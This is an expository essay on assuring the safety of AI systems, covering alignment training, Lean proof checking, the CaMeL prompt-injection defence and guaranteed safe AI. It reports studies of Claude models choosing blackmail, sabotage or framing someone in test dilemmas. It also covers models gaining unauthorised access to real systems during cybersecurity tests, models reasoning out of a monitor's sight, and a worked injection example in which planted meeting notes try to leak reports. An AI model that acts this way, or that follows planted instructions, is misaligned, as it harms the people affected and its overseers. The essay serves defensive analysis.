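Developers put much of the protection into the model itself through *alignment*, which means training it so that its behaviour and goals fit what people want. Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that alignment is intractable for opaque models rests partly on how many different faults a model may have. In their longer report, they use an example from Philip Koopman. Suppose one model has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million requests, and another has 100,000, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both models fail about once in a million requests, so after a billion requests each has failed about 1,000 times.

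By then, the developers of the model with 100 faults have probably seen all of them and can repair them. The developers of the other model have seen about 1,000 different faults, or 1% of the total, and repairing all of those lowers the failure rate by only 1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that language models have no real model of the world and only associate words statistically. That is hard to reconcile with language models that control robots from camera images and prove new theorems. The argument about rare faults doesn't depend on this claim, but it does depend on the assumption that each repair removes only one fault. If training on one kind of situation also improved a model's behaviour in very different ones, developers could repair some faults without first encountering them.

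There is some evidence that this can happen. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training data it fell to about 1%.

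They then tried conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. These are quite unlike the test, because Claude has no decision of its own to make. Training on them also brought the rate down to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did better on a broader set of tests for misbehaviour.

The result depended heavily on how the team prepared the data. In one step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, the rate was 19%. A reviewer who wanted to rely on the training would therefore have to examine such details, and it is hard to know beforehand which ones matter.

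Training a model on the test situations can also make a test misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such situations and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the test situations. An operator who saw only the blackmail results would have missed this difference.

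Even if a model behaved well in all of 3,000 staged dilemmas, the 3/n rule would show only that its rate of bad actions was no more than one in 1,000, and only for similar dilemmas. At that rate, a widely used model that met 10,000 such dilemmas a day could take up to ten bad actions a day. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

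Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a less encouraging account of the same company's models, reporting that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which showed only that training can carry over to new situations.

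Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work and now concentrates on research that could help within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour as it happens and finding its causes. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that reads the written reasoning gets less information. The team wants to improve monitors that read the network's internal activity instead.

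This suggests that a safety case can rely on alignment only to a limited extent, though it doesn't show that alignment is intractable. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that protections inside a model can help, but object that nobody can show these protections work independently of the rest of the model. If the assistant mistakes a forged email for a real one, the mistake affects both its reply and its judgement of whether the reply is safe. This is a good argument for adding checks outside the model, but it doesn't support their advice to stop trying to align models, because those checks have less to catch when the model behaves better.

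### Proofs that need no trust in their author

An outside check works best when the model's output contains everything needed to judge it. A mathematical proof is the clearest example. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that the language is well suited to mathematics written with AI because only the kernel needs to be trustworthy.

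Suppose a language model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It could write the numbers as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers, and then show that

2m + 2n = 2(m + n),

which is even. If it wrote 2(m + n) + 1 on the right by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof and the model could try again. A model that gets 99 proofs in 100 wrong wastes a lot of computing time, but the kernel still accepts only the correct one.

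This is the best case for limiting an opaque component's authority. For the inspection robot, the bound on accidents had to include the chance that the monitor's sensor would miss a danger. A proof checker has no sensor, because the whole proof is in front of it. The model's error rate drops out too, which leaves

P(accepting a wrong result) ≤ P(the kernel has a fault) + P(the formal statement is wrong).

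The first term can be very small. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, points out in *Lean* that people can export a proof and check it independently, which can reveal a fault in one checker.

Mathematicians already had a reason to want such checks, because no researcher can personally verify everything that others have proved. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". AI adds to the problem, because a model can write proofs faster than people can read them.

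As with proofs about software, people still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose engineers want to prove that the inspection robot always has room to stop. They record distances in whole centimetres and state that the distance to the barrier minus the stopping distance is never negative. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If the engineers use them, the statement is true of every robot, including one about to hit the barrier, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of it.

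A proof can also depend on an assumption its author added as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but somebody has to read the list. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much quicker than reading the proof, so the checker still saves a lot of work.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same idea to plans, schedules, software and physical designs. If a language model draws up the rota for the waste store, a short program can check that nobody has two shifts at once and that nobody's planned radiation dose is over the limit. The check does not depend on how the model arrived at the rota. The method may not work when a design is too original for the checking tool. For example, a simulator for ordinary aeroplanes may not be able to handle one whose left and right sides differ.

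A conventional program can partly check some decisions. For example, a bank's model might reject a loan application and output an explanation that the application would have been approved if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. The program could compare this explanation with the bank's lending policy and reject the decision if the two conflict. However, an explanation can fit the policy but have little to do with how the model reached the decision, so the program also has to check the decision itself against the policy.

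### Controlling where data can go

A simple program can control who receives the assistant's emails and which documents go with them, although it can't tell whether an email is well written. This control matters because language models receive instructions and data as the same kind of text. In a *prompt injection* attack, somebody hides an instruction in a document or email, and the model follows it as if it came from the user.

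Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) designed a system called CaMeL to prevent such attacks, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose the manager writes, "Send Priya the inspection report she asked for at our last meeting. Her address is in the meeting notes." CaMeL would handle a request like this as follows:

1. A language model that sees the request, but not the notes, writes a short program. The program gets the notes, finds Priya's address and the name of the report, fetches the report and sends it.
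2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs this program line by line.
3. When the program needs the address and the name of the report, another language model extracts them from the notes. This model cannot send email or use any other tool.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. If the policy does not allow the email, the interpreter blocks it or asks the manager.

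Suppose a contractor who can edit the notes has added a line telling the assistant to send every inspection report to an outside address. The model that wrote the program was not given this line, so the program still sends only one report. The line might cause the model that reads the notes to give the outside address as Priya's. But the report's label lists the people who may read it, and the outside address does not belong to any of them, so the interpreter stops and prompts the manager.

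CaMeL uses a language model in two roles, so it may have more opaque components than an ordinary assistant. But neither model can send a report to a stranger without the interpreter's check. The safety case for this claim can therefore rely on the interpreter, the labels and the policy, which engineers can analyse, without estimating how often the models are tricked.

The protection makes the system somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for a system without the protection. Requests such as "do what the landlord's email asks" are especially hard, because the model that writes the program cannot read the email.

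The guarantee covers where data goes and which actions the assistant takes, but not whether what it writes is true. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant summarise an email wrongly, no data goes to the wrong place and the interpreter has nothing to block. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If a policy is too strict, the manager will get so many approval requests that she may start approving them without reading them.

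### A configuration error

A conventional safeguard can also fail because somebody sets it up wrongly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes tests of how well Claude models could break into computers. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. In four incidents, the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

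Checking whether a computer is online does not require understanding a neural network. A few lines of code could try to reach several outside addresses before and during each test, and stop the test if they reached any of them. This would still miss a route to an address that the code did not try, so blocking all connections by default is safer than listing the forbidden ones.

The earlier bound, p × q, helps explain why the error mattered so much. The models' task in the tests was to attack a target, so a model that could reach real systems had a high probability p of doing something harmful. Nearly all the protection therefore had to come from the isolation. The probability q of a fault in the isolation has to include setup mistakes, however thoroughly engineers have verified the firewall's code. If one test environment in 100 is open to the internet, q is at least 1/100 for an environment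 picked at random, and the open one stays open in every test until somebody notices.

Finding such incidents can take a long time. One of them happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 test records had missed it. An outside partner had built all the tests, and Anthropic has since set requirements that such partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

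Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes them partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' own behaviour. The company argues that isolation can only be one layer of protection and that Claude should behave well when other layers fail. The same reasoning applies to CaMeL. If somebody mistakenly gave the outside address permission to read the report, the interpreter would let the email through, and only the models' resistance to the trick could prevent the leak.

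### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof checking from mathematics to actions in the world. The proposal has three parts: a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which states mathematically what must not happen; and a *verifier*, which checks that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the world model. The British research agency ARIA has a related programme called Safeguarded AI.

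For the waste store, the world model would describe how the robot, the drums and the workers can move. The specification might require the probability of the robot touching a worker to be below one in a million per shift. An AI system, however opaque, would produce a plan and a proof that it meets this limit. The robot would carry out the plan only if the verifier accepted the proof.

The guarantee holds only where the world model is accurate. If the model assumes that workers never move faster than 1.5 metres per second, the proof does not cover a worker who runs. An AI could help write a more detailed model, but people would then have more to check.

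Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, object that the proposal explicitly covers only three of the eight steps in developing a critical system: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them. It does not explicitly cover the steps they consider most difficult and prone to failure, which are analysing the hazards, checking that the requirements deal with all of them, and making the overall safety case. They say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and they trace such accidents to requirements that did not deal with every hazard, as with the 737 MAX.

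This is a strong objection to the word "guaranteed" but a weaker one to the method. Verification has a good record in aviation partly because engineers understand the software they are verifying. Verifying opaque AI is much harder, so a reliable way to do it would be valuable even if the other steps remained as difficult as they are now. Bloomfield and Rushby also called the proposal speculative in 2025. AI models have since become much better at writing proofs, which makes the verifier more feasible but helps less with the world model and the specification.

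Open-ended tasks pose a more basic problem, because nobody can write down beforehand exactly what counts as doing them well. An example is the manager asking her assistant to "deal with the complaints about the late inspections". Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual standard for such work as "I know it when I see it". A model can also cause harm by doing exactly what its user asked, for example by helping to find weaknesses in somebody else's computers.

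Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that a safety specification only has to rule out particular harms, as CaMeL's policies do, and need not define a good answer. The manager could require, for instance, that the assistant never sends personal medical data outside the company and never promises a payment. The data rule is easier to enforce if the files already have labels. A program enforcing the payment rule would have to recognise a promise in ordinary language, which probably requires another language model.

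Other harms depend on whether the assistant's statements are true. For example, it might email a worker that a drum is safe to open when it isn't. The email goes to the right person and contains nothing confidential, so a policy about data would allow it. The manager could read every email before it goes out, but people who supervise automation often come to trust it completely. Another language model could check the emails, but it might make the same mistake.

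For this hazard, the store can instead fit the drum with a simple radiation detector that sounds an alarm when someone starts to lift the lid, regardless of what the email said. But if the assistant misstates a clause in a contract, no instrument can detect the error, so the manager has to read the clause herself or accept the risk.
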